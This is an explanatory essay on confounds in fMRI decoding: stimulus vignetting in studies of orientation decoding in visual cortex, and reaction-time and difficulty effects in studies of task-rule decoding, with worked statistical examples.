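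In another 2005 experiment, Kamitani and Tong trained a classifier on fMRI responses to single gratings, then tested it while people looked at two overlapping gratings and attended to one. The classifier identified the attended orientation with close to 80% accuracy, although the image was the same whichever grating they attended to. Freeman and colleagues accept this as evidence that attention shifts activity in the visual cortex toward the pattern for the attended orientation, and they note that this conclusion holds whether the pattern comes from columns or from a coarse map.

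## How the edge of a stimulus can imitate orientation tuning

The hyperacuity account and the radial-bias account both assume that a voxel responds more strongly to some orientations because of the neurons it contains. Carlson (2014), in *Orientation Decoding in Human Visual Cortex*, showed that decoding could work even if this assumption is false. He simulated a V1 in which every voxel contained neurons for all orientations in equal proportion. The voxels' activity still differed between gratings because of differences that arose at the gratings' edges.

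Experimenters usually show a grating through an aperture, such as a ring around the point of fixation. At the border of the ring, the response depends on the angle between the border and the stripes. Carlson called this an edge effect. The later name, vignetting, is more accurate because a gradual fade has the same effect as a sharp edge.

### How an aperture changes a grating

Any image is a sum of gratings that differ in orientation and in spatial frequency, the number of stripes per degree of visual angle. An endless grating is a single term in this sum, but a grating cut off by an aperture needs additional gratings to cancel its stripes outside the aperture.

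Take vertical stripes with one cycle per degree, so that brightness varies with horizontal position *x* as cos(2π*x*). An aperture multiplies this image by a second image, which is itself a constant plus a sum of gratings. The constant keeps the original stripes. To see what the rest does, we can take one grating from the aperture, with half a cycle per degree, and use the identity

cos A · cos B = ½ cos(A + B) + ½ cos(A − B).

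If the edges of the aperture are vertical, like the stripes, the aperture's grating is cos(π*x*). Multiplying it by the stripes gives two vertical gratings, with 1.5 and 0.5 cycles per degree. An edge parallel to the stripes therefore changes the spatial frequency but not the orientation.

If the edges are horizontal, the aperture's grating is cos(π*y*), where *y* is vertical position. The product consists of two gratings, one tilted about 27° to each side of vertical, both with a spatial frequency of about 1.12 cycles per degree. An edge perpendicular to the stripes therefore adds new orientations and barely changes the spatial frequency.

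A V1 neuron responds to a limited range of orientations and spatial frequencies within its receptive field, the part of the visual field that can activate it. Suppose that a neuron tuned to one cycle per degree responds to a band half an octave wide, or about 0.84 to 1.19 cycles per degree. The leaning gratings fall inside this band, while the vertical gratings at 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per degree fall outside it. Suppose also that a voxel sums the responses of neurons that share this frequency tuning and together cover every orientation. The voxel responds to the energy that a perpendicular edge scatters but not to the energy that a parallel edge scatters. It therefore responds more when the stripes meet the edge at a right angle, even though it has no preferred orientation.

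A vertical grating meets the border of a ring at a right angle at the top and bottom, where the border is horizontal, and a horizontal grating meets it at a right angle at the left and right. Each grating therefore produces extra activity where its stripes point toward the centre of gaze, the same pattern that a radial bias in the neurons would produce.

This calculation follows one component at one spatial frequency. According to *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, averaging the full model over all spatial frequencies gave the same predictions, but the size and spatial extent of vignetting may depend on how the model converts energy into a response.

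### Turning the preferences by 90 degrees

Clifford and Mannion suggested in 2015 that Carlson's result was an artefact of his simulation. In *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* (2018), Roth, Heeger and Merriam avoided this objection with a model whose filters cover all positions, orientations and spatial frequencies evenly. At each position, pairs of filters measure the energy of the image at every combination of six orientations and 15 spatial frequencies. Roth and colleagues added up the energy across all six orientations at the spatial frequency with the strongest response, and treated the total as the response of a voxel at that position.

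The model received the 16 gratings from Freeman's 2011 experiment, in the same ring with the same blurred borders. It summed its responses across orientations, which should have removed any orientation preference, but the simulated voxels responded most to radial orientations, as the real ones had in 2011. Heeger and Merriam, who helped build the model, had also co-authored the 2011 study, so the model cast doubt on their own earlier explanation of the map.

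A plain ring cannot distinguish vignetting from a radial bias, since both predict the same responses. Roth and colleagues therefore multiplied their gratings by a second pattern that filled the stimulus with borders. The radial modulator consisted of concentric rings, and the angular modulator consisted of wedges pointing at the centre of gaze. The grating's stripes cross the ring borders at a right angle where the stripes are radial, and the wedge borders where they are tangential (perpendicular to radial). If vignetting determines the response, a voxel's preferred orientation should turn by 90° when wedges replace rings, but if the neurons themselves prefer radial orientations, it should stay the same.

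Thirteen people took part, five in a 3-tesla scanner (tesla measures magnetic field strength) with voxels of about 2 mm and eight in a 7-tesla scanner with voxels of 1.2 or 0.9 mm. The grating turned as in Freeman's experiment, while the rings or wedges stayed fixed throughout a run, so a signal that followed the turning had to come from the grating or from its interaction with the pattern. Participants judged small changes in the brightness of the fixation cross throughout the run, which kept their attention away from the gratings.

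As the model had predicted, voxels preferred radial orientations with the rings and tangential ones with the wedges, in both scanners and at every voxel size.

Roth and colleagues then trained a classifier on one pattern and tested it on the other. It performed below chance (p < 0.0001), which is more informative than performance at chance. Suppose a classifier learns from the rings that activity above and below the centre of gaze means "vertical". With the wedges, a horizontal grating produces that activity, so the classifier consistently mislabels it as "vertical". When Roth and colleagues shifted the labels for one pattern by 90°, accuracy rose well above chance. It was slightly but significantly lower than when the training and test data came from the same pattern (p = 0.046).

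That small difference could come from the circular inner and outer borders that both stimuli shared, since the borders' effect would not turn with the pattern. It could also come from orientation information unrelated to the aperture, a possibility Roth and colleagues say they cannot rule out.

The experiment shows that vignetting can overwhelm any other orientation signal in V1. But the rings and wedges were ideal for producing vignetting, because almost every part of the stimulus was close to a border. A plain grating in a wide ring has borders only at its inner and outer edges, so vignetting may contribute much less to the orientation signal it produces.

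Blurring the border spreads the effect over a larger part of the visual field without removing it. Some researchers had softened the edges of their gratings to eliminate effects of this kind. Roth and colleagues also used modulators that faded in and out as smooth waves, with no edges, and found about the same amount of vignetting.

### Neurons that do not prefer any orientation

The calculation for a voxel also applies to a single neuron that has a preferred spatial frequency but no preferred orientation. If the neuron's receptive field lies across a border, it should respond more when the stripes cross the border at a right angle. A researcher could then mistake it for a neuron tuned to orientation.

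Roth and colleagues raise this possibility for two studies of the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye to the cortex. In one, researchers decoded orientation from human fMRI responses to ring-shaped gratings. In the other, researchers recorded orientation tuning in mice, using a grating that filled the whole screen. Mouse receptive fields are at least ten times as large as those of primates, so many of them may have overlapped the edges of the screen.

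One reviewer of the paper, Kendrick Kay, thought it was not yet clear that single-neuron studies needed reinterpretation. Later work on mice made his caution harder to maintain. In *Stimulus edges induce orientation tuning in superior colliculus*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that the edges of a grating increase the apparent orientation selectivity of neurons in the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain. Vignetting is therefore a stimulus design problem that affects other recording methods as well as fMRI.

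### How well the model predicts individual voxels

Roth and colleagues also used their model to predict the orientation preferences of individual voxels. In a separate session, they estimated each voxel's population receptive field, the region of the visual field to which its neurons jointly respond. They used the model's preferred orientation in that region as the prediction. The circular correlation between predicted and measured preferences was 0.26 for the rings and 0.20 for the wedges (p < 0.0001 for both).

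These correlations are low. In Freeman's 2011 data, a voxel's angular position alone correlated with its preferred orientation at 0.52, though with a different stimulus. Roth and colleagues point to the simplicity of the model and to noise in the receptive fields, the measured preferences and the alignment of sessions. Each of these would lower the correlation, but they did not estimate by how much.

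In the reviews published with the paper by Roth and colleagues, two of the three reviewers objected to the manuscript's conclusion, drawn from the correlations, that vignetting was "a primary source" of the coarse bias. The reviewing editor, Floris de Lange, found this bold given the size of the correlations. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a co-author of the Alink studies on the other side of the debate, added that even a terrible model can explain a tiny part of the data with very high significance. Judging whether a model is good requires comparing it with other models or estimating the highest correlation that the noise allows. Roth and colleagues removed the sentence that called vignetting "a primary source". *Vision*, a commentary on the paper, also calls the correlation modest and says that it leaves room for other sources of orientation information.

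The objection is correct, but it leaves the paper's main evidence intact. The preferences turned by 90° when the pattern changed, and this result does not depend on how precisely the model predicts a given voxel. The low correlations do matter for the stronger claim that little besides vignetting is involved. Roth and colleagues told the reviewers that vignetting is probably the only source of information in ordinary orientation decoding, but acknowledged that their experiment could not settle this. In the paper, they write that columns and a true radial bias may exist and that vignetting may hide them.

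Kriegeskorte also complained that Roth and colleagues asked others to reinterpret their results while sparing Freeman's 2011 study, which was probably more vulnerable than most. Its ring was only 5° wide, so no part of the grating was far from a border. Kamitani and Tong's ring ran from 1.5° to 10° and extended further toward the centre of gaze, where receptive fields are small and many would not touch a border. Roth and colleagues replied that vignetting is fully consistent with the 2011 conclusion because it produces a coarse map. That is true of the conclusion that decoding relies on maps instead of columns. But if vignetting produced the map, the map reflects the shape of the stimulus and is no longer evidence that V1 neurons favour radial orientations.

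### Decoding far from the border

If vignetting is the only source of information, decoding should work best for voxels whose receptive fields touch a border and should fail far from one. Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues tested this prediction with a large ring-shaped grating in *Edge-related activity is not necessary to explain orientation decoding* (2017). Carlson co-authored the paper, so it was partly a test of his own proposal. The team estimated each voxel's receptive field and measured how well a classifier performed with voxels responding to different parts of the stimulus.

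Wardle and colleagues could decode orientation across the whole stimulus. Carlson's simulation predicted peaks in accuracy at both the inner and outer borders, but accuracy peaked only near the inner one. They then checked which voxels had the largest classifier weights. These voxels were distributed almost at random, with a slight bias toward the centre of gaze, and did not cluster at the borders.

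The weights are weak evidence, since a large weight may only cancel noise. The missing outer peak is better evidence, but only if the signal is about equally good at both borders. In Alink's 2013 data, V1 responded more strongly to the inner part of the stimuli, and such a difference could hide an outer peak.

Roth and colleagues doubt that any test of this type can succeed. Researchers model population receptive fields as bell-shaped curves, but real ones often have long tails, so a voxel centred far from a border may still respond to it a little. Kriegeskorte had suggested separating the voxels that respond to the border from those that don't. Roth and colleagues objected that failing to detect a response does not show there is none, and that classifiers are good at using the weak signals this selection would miss.

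They are right about the statistics, but the argument makes vignetting almost impossible to exclude, because a large enough tail could account for decoding anywhere. A quantitative comparison would be fairer. Responses are weaker in the tails than at the centre, so if the tails were the only source of decoding, accuracy should decline steadily away from both borders. Wardle and colleagues found this decline only on the inner side.

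### Spirals and opposite preferences

Alink and colleagues used clockwise and anticlockwise spirals, which avoid the problem of distance. Every stripe meets the circular border at 45° and the two spirals are mirror images, so the border should add the same total energy to both. Vignetting therefore cannot explain why a classifier can tell them apart.

Alink and colleagues reanalysed the data from these gratings and spirals in their 2017 study, which reported opposite preferences in neighbouring voxels. Looking for opposite preferences avoids a weakness of the earlier filtering studies. Neighbouring voxels contain different amounts of grey matter, so even a perfectly smooth neural signal can appear strong in one voxel and weak in the next, making a coarse map look finely patterned. But a difference in sensitivity only changes the size of a preference and cannot turn a preference for radial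 orientations into a preference for tangential ones.

Alink and colleagues examined four patches of V1, each representing the middle third of a visual-field quadrant. Within a patch, one grating was roughly radial and the other roughly tangential, while one spiral was roughly vertical and the other roughly horizontal. They used the training data to sort the voxels into sets by preference, then decoded the test data with each set separately. A preference that came only from noise would not recur in the test data.

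| Voxels given to the classifier | Accuracy (chance 50%) |
|---|---|
| Gratings, all voxels | 74% |
| Gratings, radial preference | 75% |
| Gratings, tangential preference | 63% |
| Spirals, all voxels | 68% |
| Spirals, vertical preference | 68% |
| Spirals, horizontal preference | 56% |

The coarse biases were present but small. About 56% of the voxels preferred the radial grating and 44% the tangential one, and the average difference in response was less than 2% of the response to the gratings.

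Roth and colleagues suggest that vignetting within Alink's stimuli explains why some voxels preferred tangential gratings. Thin grey lines divided the stimuli into 36 tiles, and some of these lines ran toward the centre of gaze, like the borders of Roth's wedges. Vignetting along these lines should produce voxels with tangential preferences among those with radial ones. Kriegeskorte agreed that the reasoning made sense and suggested a simulation to check the size of the effect.

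This explanation does not work for the spirals, whose stripes also meet the radial lines at 45°. Their 68% accuracy must come from something other than vignetting, such as a smooth map of vertical preference. The voxels that preferred horizontal orientations suggest that such a map is not the complete explanation, but their result is the weakest in the table, with 56% accuracy and p < 0.04 in a one-sided test. These voxels also scored only 0.09 for how well their preferences recurred in new data, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), compared with 0.33 for the radial ones. There is strong evidence that V1 contains orientation signals unrelated to vignetting, but the claim that some of them are finely patterned rests on much smaller effects.

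Another test was whether decoding survives a small shift of the voxels. In their 2013 study, Freeman, Heeger and Merriam moved the scanner's slices by 1 mm, half a voxel, between odd and even runs, and accuracy did not change. A half-voxel shift, like the small misalignment between scanning days, should weaken a columnar signal without removing it, so this result is not decisive. Roth and colleagues consider it decisive because they think the shift should have eradicated any information from columns.

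Alink and colleagues did find that shifting the test data by 1 mm after the scan significantly reduced accuracy for four of the six rows in the table. But their method produces the half-voxel shift by averaging neighbouring voxels, which blurs the pattern and could lower accuracy by itself. At 6 mm, accuracy approached chance, but the cortex is only a few millimetres thick, so many of the shifted voxels would have left the grey matter they started in. That would lower accuracy even if the map were coarse.

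Even if the opposite preferences are real, they may not come directly from columns. Alink and colleagues suggest that they arise from veins about as wide as a voxel. If a vein's branches happened to drain more columns of one orientation, the surrounding voxel would prefer that orientation. The information would originate in the columns, but the blood vessels would determine its spatial pattern.

### Orientation in photographs

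Another way to deal with vignetting is to model it and look for any orientation tuning that remains. Roth and Merriam, who also worked on the rings and wedges, did this with Kay in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*. They used existing 7-tesla fMRI recordings of eight people, who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions.

They fitted two models to every voxel. Both measured the energy of each photograph within the voxel's receptive field. The constrained model gave a separate weight to each spatial frequency but treated all orientations alike, so it could reproduce the effects of vignetting but not effects that depended on true orientation preference. The full model also had a separate weight for each orientation, which raised the number of parameters from 8 to 57.

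The two models did about equally well on photographs that had not been used to fit them. The full model explained 3.11% of the variance on average and the constrained model 3.10%, with medians of 2.04% and 2.12%. Orientation preference adds almost nothing by this measure, but the full model has 57 parameters and fits noise as well as signal, which makes it less accurate on new images. Its advantage grew with the quality of a voxel's data, as one would expect if there were a real preference that could be detected only in the better voxels.

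The main evidence is a map of each voxel's preferred orientation, which the researchers derived from the fitted full model. The preferences changed smoothly across the visual field. They were closer to a radial map than to a vertical one or to a map in which each voxel prefers whichever of horizontal and vertical is nearer to radial. The match was best 2° to 4° from the centre of gaze, and near the horizontal and vertical axes of the visual field.

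To check that vignetting had not produced the map, they subtracted what the constrained model could explain and fitted the full model to the remainder. The resulting map was nearly identical. When they instead fitted the full model to the constrained model's predictions, the preferences were disorganized. These results are good evidence for a radial bias in V1 itself, provided that the constrained model describes vignetting correctly.

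So Freeman's 2011 explanation may have been right about the brain even though his stimulus could not prove it. The size of the true bias remains unclear. *Mapping spatial frequency preferences across human primary visual cortex*, which used a different model, reports an overall preference for vertical gratings and no radial bias, whereas the study of photographs found a radial bias and no evidence for a vertical one. The spatial frequency study presents its result cautiously, because the stimulus can induce orientation preferences in voxels whose neurons have none.

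The study of photographs involved no decoding, and its researchers say it is not direct evidence about which spatial scale a classifier uses. They think fMRI probably picks up both coarse and fine orientation signals, in proportions that depend on voxel size, the scanning method, nearby veins and the stimulus.

### Looking for the columns directly

Smaller voxels should make columnar signals easier to find, because a voxel narrower than a column should mostly contain neurons with similar preferences. The effect of vignetting should not change with voxel size, because neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places and so are affected by the same border. Roth and colleagues found that vignetting dominated as much with 0.9 mm voxels as with 2 mm voxels, and concluded that it is the main source of orientation information with voxels of 1 mm or larger.

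The 2008 map of human orientation columns by Yacoub and colleagues came from a 7-tesla scanner. *Decoding and the spatial scale of cortical organization*, a 2013 symposium abstract, reports that a classifier could still identify orientation after researchers averaged high-resolution data into 3 mm voxels. The classifier also succeeded with only the fine part of the pattern, at about 0.4 cycles per millimetre, and did slightly worse with only the coarse part, at about 0.1 cycles per millimetre. The abstract concludes that local irregularities in the columns can contribute to decoding at low resolution. Freeman's objection to filtering applies here too, because a coarse map also has fine components.

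A more recent attempt to find the columns failed. *Orientation columns in V1 cannot be detected with fMRI* (Olman, 2025), a conference abstract, describes recordings with 0.6 mm voxels from 13 people who viewed large gratings in eight orientations. Responses were strong, with about 76% of the voxels in the selected parts of V1 responding to the stimuli. But the voxels' orientation preferences in the first half of a session did not match those in the second half, and their average selectivity did not differ from what noise would produce. The data did contain a reliable radial bias.

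These seemingly contradictory results concern different scanning sessions and possibly different signals. Olman used gradient-echo imaging, the most common kind of fMRI, and the study of photographs lists the scanning method among the factors that determine how much of the fine signal is visible. Small voxels are also noisier. A 0.6 mm voxel has less than a hundredth of the volume of a 3 mm voxel, so a preference could exist but be too faint to detect consistently within a single session. Researchers can detect a radial bias despite this noise by averaging neighbouring voxels, because the bias runs in the same direction in many of them.

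Olman's title is therefore broader than her evidence, which shows that one common method did not detect columns in 13 people at this resolution. The result is still a problem for anyone who treats columnar information as the default explanation for decoding at 2 or 3 mm, because only the coarse signal was reliable even with voxels about as wide as a column.

### Remembered orientations

*No evidence for confounding orientation-dependent fixational eye movements under baseline conditions* notes that researchers have also decoded orientations that people hold in working memory. One example is Harrison and Tong's 2009 study. Roth and colleagues list it among the experiments with gratings in a ring, for which their model predicts a radial bias.

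After the grating disappears, the screen no longer has a border to scatter the grating's energy, but vignetting could still influence decoding through what the brain stores. If remembering a grating partly restores V1's original response to it, the restored response would include the extra activity at the border of the ring. A classifier could then decode the orientation from that coarse pattern. Alternatively, the brain might keep the orientation but discard the other details of the image.

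Radial and angular patterns can separate these possibilities, and Duan and Curtis later used them to study remembered orientations. Suppose a classifier is trained on activity from people remembering gratings they saw through rings, then tested on activity from the same people remembering gratings they saw through wedges. If V1 restores its original response, accuracy should fall below chance and recover when the labels are shifted by 90°, as it did in Roth's experiment with visible gratings. If the brain keeps only the orientation, the classifier should work without the shift. V1 activity depends on what the person remembers in both cases, but only in the second would the classifier decode a memory of orientation that is independent of the stimulus's edges.

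## Reaction time and difficulty in the decoding of task rules

A task rule tells a person how to respond to a stimulus. Under rule A, for example, people press the left button for a circle and the right button for a square, and under rule B they do the reverse. The same shapes and button presses occur under both rules, but a classifier that can tell the rules apart from activity in the prefrontal cortex may be detecting a difference in difficulty rather than a representation of the rule. People often find one rule harder and respond more slowly under it, and fMRI signals depend on how long people take to respond. In V1, researchers could compare a decodable signal with a known layout of columns. They have no comparable map of rules in the prefrontal cortex, so it is harder to notice when a signal comes from difficulty.

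### Why slow trials look different in the scanner

Over short intervals, the blood response grows roughly in proportion to how long the neurons are active. If a region is active from the moment a stimulus appears until the person presses a button, a 1.2-second trial should produce a response about 20% larger than a 1-second trial. More intense activity during a 1-second trial would look much the same. *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies* describes the concern that two conditions may differ in activation only because people take longer to process the stimulus in one of them, even though both involve the same neural mechanism.

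In *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter*, Yarkoni, Barch and colleagues (2009) looked for effects of reaction time that hold across tasks (BOLD is the blood-oxygen signal that fMRI records). They reanalysed five experiments with 252 people in total, who had done memory tasks, chosen cards for money or rated emotional pictures, words and faces. They estimated the effect of reaction time separately at seven time points after the stimulus, rather than assuming a shape for the BOLD response. They counted a region only if the effect was significant in all five experiments.

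In all 33 regions that met this strict criterion, the response came later on slow trials. It was also larger on those trials in frontal regions, some parietal regions and the thalamus. Six of the 33 regions were in white matter, the fibers that connect brain areas, where researchers usually expect little fMRI signal.

Slow trials can differ from fast ones in other ways, such as having more errors. Yarkoni and colleagues checked for this in the largest experiment, in which 102 people compared each face or word with the one three items earlier. The effect of reaction time remained significant in all 33 regions after they accounted for errors, kind of stimulus, emotion condition and type of trial. It also remained after they corrected for head movement and practice. When they analysed the three types of trial separately, the effect was significant in 33, 32 and 23 regions, and the type with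 only 23 significant regions made up just 16% of the trials. The signal therefore varies with reaction time even when the task stays the same.

A classifier can distinguish two task rules even if one only delays the fMRI response without making it larger. Suppose the response climbs to a peak of 1% over 5 seconds, about 0.2% per second. If one rule delays the response by 0.3 seconds, an image taken during the climb will show a signal about 0.06% lower under that rule, and an image taken during the decline will show a higher signal. A classifier that receives a single image per trial can use this difference.

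Sometimes reaction time accounts for the whole difference between two conditions. In *Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth*, Kim, Carp and colleagues (2013) asked 28 people aged 8 to 18 to pick out the odd digit in a string of three characters. On incongruent trials, both the digit's position and the distracting characters suggested the wrong button. These trials took an average of 970 milliseconds, against 687 for congruent trials, and produced more activity in the posterior medial frontal cortex, a region that researchers associate with conflict between responses.

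Kim and colleagues then paired congruent and incongruent trials whose reaction times differed by no more than 10 milliseconds. This reduced the average difference from 283 milliseconds to 1, and the two conditions produced equivalent activity in the region. Matching also cut the average number of trials from 226 to 77. To check that the loss of trials was not responsible, they assembled a comparison set of 77 trials that kept the original difference in reaction time. The extra activity may still reflect conflict, since conflict is one reason people respond slowly. But the matched trials provide no evidence that the region distinguishes the conditions beyond their difference in reaction time.

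Slower responses don't always go with more brain activity. *Default Network Activity Is Associated with Better Performance in a Vigilance Task* lists early visual cortex among the regions that were more active when people responded slowly. *Task-related hemodynamic responses in human early visual cortex* reports the opposite for correct trials, both easy and hard, with larger hemodynamic responses when people were fast. The researchers in the second study suspected that arousal was involved. Because even the sign of the effect varies between tasks, anyone correcting for reaction time has to estimate the slope from their own data rather than assume a standard one.

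The effects may also extend beyond Yarkoni's 33 regions. Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered*, decoded reaction time and confidence from activity across the cortex. An effect that occurs in different places in different people will be faint on a group map, but a classifier trained on one person at a time can use it, and most rule-decoding studies train their classifiers this way.

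### How opposite differences add up

Researchers often try to control for difficulty by choosing rules that are equally hard on average. Todd and colleagues showed that this works for a classical group analysis but not for decoding, because decoding accuracy does not depend on which condition gave the larger response.

Suppose a brain region carries no information about rules but responds more strongly when a task is hard. Half the participants find rule A harder, and the other half find rule B harder. In each person, the harder rule raises the mean response by half the standard deviation across trials of the same rule.

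The best threshold for a classifier lies midway between the two means, a quarter of a standard deviation from each. If the responses follow a normal distribution, the proportion of trials on the correct side of the threshold is

Φ(0.25) = 0.599,

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. The expected accuracy is therefore about 60%, whichever rule the person finds harder.

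| | People who find A harder | People who find B harder | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to A minus response to B, in standard deviations | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Expected decoding accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |

With 20 participants and 100 test trials each, chance variation in the group's mean accuracy is only about 1.1 percentage points. The expected accuracy exceeds 50% by nine times that amount, so the decoding test would almost certainly be significant.

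With more voxels, difficulty alone would produce higher accuracy. If four voxels had the same difference and independent noise, the separation between the rules would double to one standard deviation, and accuracy would rise to 69%. With sixteen such voxels, accuracy would reach 84%.

The participants also need not fall into two equal camps. Let δ be the difference between the responses to A and B in one person, measured in standard deviations of that person's trials. Suppose that δ varies across people according to a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. A person's expected accuracy is Φ(|δ|/2), where the vertical bars remove the sign of the difference. The average over people works out as

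½ + arctan(τ/2)/π,

with the angle in radians. For τ = 0.5, this is 57.8%. The average is exactly 50% only if τ is zero, which means that nobody's response differs between the rules. Choosing rules that are equally hard on average makes the mean of δ zero but does nothing to reduce τ.

Counterbalancing across participants can even create the problem. Suppose people notice a blue cue more easily than a yellow one. If blue stands for rule A in half the participants and rule B in the other half, the effect of colour cancels in the classical group average. But within each person, each colour always goes with one rule, so a classifier trained on that person can use the colour or the extra effort it causes. To prevent this, researchers would have to use both colours for both rules in every participant.

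Something trivial can make one condition easier than the other for a particular person. Discover Magazine's account of the argument gives the example of a hypothetical experiment on thinking about apples and bananas. People might find it easier to imagine whichever fruit they ate for breakfast.

### Two experiments on rules

Todd and colleagues tested their argument with a new fMRI experiment. A standard decoding analysis appeared to reveal rule representations in regions of the prefrontal cortex, as several studies had recently reported. The classical analysis found no difference between the rules. Reaction times did not differ between the rules across the group, but they did differ within individual participants. When Todd and colleagues controlled for these differences with linear regression, the decoding result disappeared.

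An effect of difficulty that ran in opposite directions in different people would produce successful decoding and a null classical result. So could a real rule code, if neurons for the two rules were intermixed and each person's voxels happened to sample them differently. Therefore, only the control for reaction time in this experiment favours difficulty over a rule code. But this control could also remove some real rule information, for example if people represented one rule less clearly and responded more slowly because of it.

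An effect that stops being significant has not necessarily fallen to zero. Todd and colleagues wrote that controlling for reaction time eliminated their decoding results. *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, a 2014 comment by Woolgar, Golland and Bode, describes the same control as reducing the classifier's ability to distinguish the rules. The milder wording is safer, but even a reduction means that part of the apparent rule signal varied with reaction time.

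Woolgar and colleagues accepted Todd's argument but asked how much it matters in practice. They compared two ways of removing the effect of reaction time from their own rule-decoding data, and both had a negligible effect on decoding. This result did not depend on the details of how they modeled reaction time, so a poor choice of correction is unlikely to explain it.

The two experiments don't contradict each other. Todd's argument implies that reaction time differences can produce successful decoding, and the size of this effect depends on several quantities that vary between experiments.

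One factor is how much each person's reaction time differs between the rules. If the signal in a region rises by one standard deviation for every extra second of reaction time, a 500-millisecond difference between the rules gives the 60% accuracy of the earlier example, but a 50-millisecond difference gives only 51%. If Woolgar's participants were about equally fast under both rules, the correction had little to remove.

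How steeply the signal rises with reaction time matters as much as the difference in reaction time between rules. Where the signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation per second, even a difference of 500 milliseconds gives a decoding accuracy of only 51%. Yarkoni and colleagues found larger responses on slow trials mostly in frontal regions, so data from the same participants could provide strong evidence of a confound in one region and none in another.

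The effect of correcting for reaction time also depends on how much other information the classifier has. Suppose that reaction time separates the rules by half a standard deviation, as before, and that other voxels contain a real rule code that separates them by a full standard deviation. If the noise is independent, the two sources together separate the rules by √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12 standard deviations, which gives an accuracy of 71%. Removing reaction time lowers accuracy to 69%. Without the rule code, it would lower accuracy from 60% to 50%. So when the correction barely changes accuracy, reaction time may have produced hardly any signal, or it may have produced a substantial signal that another source made redundant. That source could be a rule code or any other consistent difference between the conditions.

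Comparing participants could help to separate these possibilities. If reaction time is the only source of information, decoding accuracy should be near chance in people who were equally fast under both rules and should increase with the size of the speed difference, whichever rule was slower. If the region has a rule code, decoding accuracy should remain above chance even in people who were equally fast.

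This comparison can mislead because a relationship across people can differ from the relationship within each person. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from more than 4,000 people and found that associations between brain activity and behaviour across people reversed within individuals. In a rule experiment, attentive participants might have both smaller differences in reaction time between rules and cleaner brain signals. Their decoding accuracy could then be high despite a small confound, which would hide the relationship the comparison is meant to detect.

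Equal reaction times also do not guarantee equal difficulty. A person can put more effort into the harder rule and respond just as quickly. Correcting for reaction time would leave this difference in effort in the data, so a classifier that still decodes the rules above chance after the correction could be relying on difficulty.

### Checks for reaction time in later studies

Some later decoding studies check for effects of reaction time, but the checks vary in how much they could detect. *Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks* examined these two networks while people did multistep tasks. The multiple-demand network consists mainly of frontal and parietal regions that become active in many kinds of difficult tasks. The default mode network is usually less active when people concentrate on an external task.

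The study measured how much the activity patterns differed between conditions. People responded faster in some conditions than in others, so the study added the difference in reaction time as a second predictor of the difference between patterns. It explained no additional variance in either network. Activity in the default mode network still distinguished the tasks (p = 0.02), with an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, while activity in the multiple-demand network did not (p = 0.40).

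This check suits Todd's problem. The researchers used a cross-validated difference in reaction time, which is usually the product of the differences from two separate parts of the data. This product tends to be positive whichever condition is slower, so it ignores direction, as the difference between patterns does. Signed differences in reaction time would cancel across participants and could miss the confound.

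The location of the effect also suggests that difficulty did not produce the task information. If it had, we would expect to find that information in the multiple-demand network at least as readily as in the default mode network. But this argument applies only to the distinction between tasks. Both networks also distinguished the steps within a task, and for that result the added predictor is the only evidence against a reaction time confound.

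*Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* compared judgements about oneself with judgements about another person. People were slower when they judged themselves. A classifier distinguished the two kinds of judgement from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex with 63.14% accuracy. The researchers then divided the blocks of trials into slow and fast ones and trained a classifier to distinguish those. Its accuracy was 51.71%, which was not significantly above chance and was significantly below the accuracy for the two kinds of judgement (p = 0.002). They concluded that reaction time was unlikely to explain the original result.

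The logic is sound, since a classifier cannot use reaction time in a region where reaction time does not affect activity. But the researchers also searched the whole brain for areas that distinguished slow blocks from fast ones and found none. Reaction time had widespread effects in the data of Yarkoni and colleagues and of Nakuci and colleagues, so the search should have found some. The check was probably not very sensitive, perhaps because averaging over a block evens out much of the variation between trials. It would have been more convincing if it had detected effects of reaction time elsewhere in the brain but not in the medial prefrontal cortex.

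### What a group test on accuracies can establish

The usual group test compares participants' mean decoding accuracy with chance. *Behavioral and Decoding Analyses*, the analysis code for a study of rule decoding, runs a t-test on the accuracies and estimates chance by shuffling the labels. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* decoded several kinds of information from people applying complex rules and used Bayesian t-tests to compare the group's accuracies with 50%.

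Neither way of setting chance level controls for reaction time. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the rule and the brain activity, whether that link comes from a rule code or from slower responses under one rule. In both cases, accuracy with the real labels will exceed accuracy with shuffled labels.

Even without a confound, a significant group test on accuracies supports a weaker conclusion than a significant classical test, as Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes explained in 2016. A person's measured accuracy can fall below 50% by chance, but their true accuracy, which we would find with unlimited test trials, cannot be below 50% as long as the training and test trials come from the same conditions. At worst, the activity contains no information and the true accuracy is 50%. So if the true accuracies in a population average 50%, everyone's must be 50%, because nobody can be below it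 to offset someone above it.

The null hypothesis of the group test is therefore that nobody in the population has any decodable information, so rejecting it shows only that some people do. The null hypothesis of the classical test is that there is no average effect in one direction, though individuals may differ. Rejecting it shows that the effect has a consistent direction on average, which is more informative about the population.

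A few participants can make the test on accuracies significant. Suppose four of 20 people find one rule harder by one standard deviation, and the other 16 show no difference. The four have a true accuracy of 69% and the rest 50%, so the mean is 53.8%. With 200 test trials per person, the expected t-value is about 2, which is above the usual one-sided threshold of 1.73 for 20 people. The researchers would more often than not report that the region distinguishes the rules, although it does so in only a fifth of the participants and only because of difficulty.

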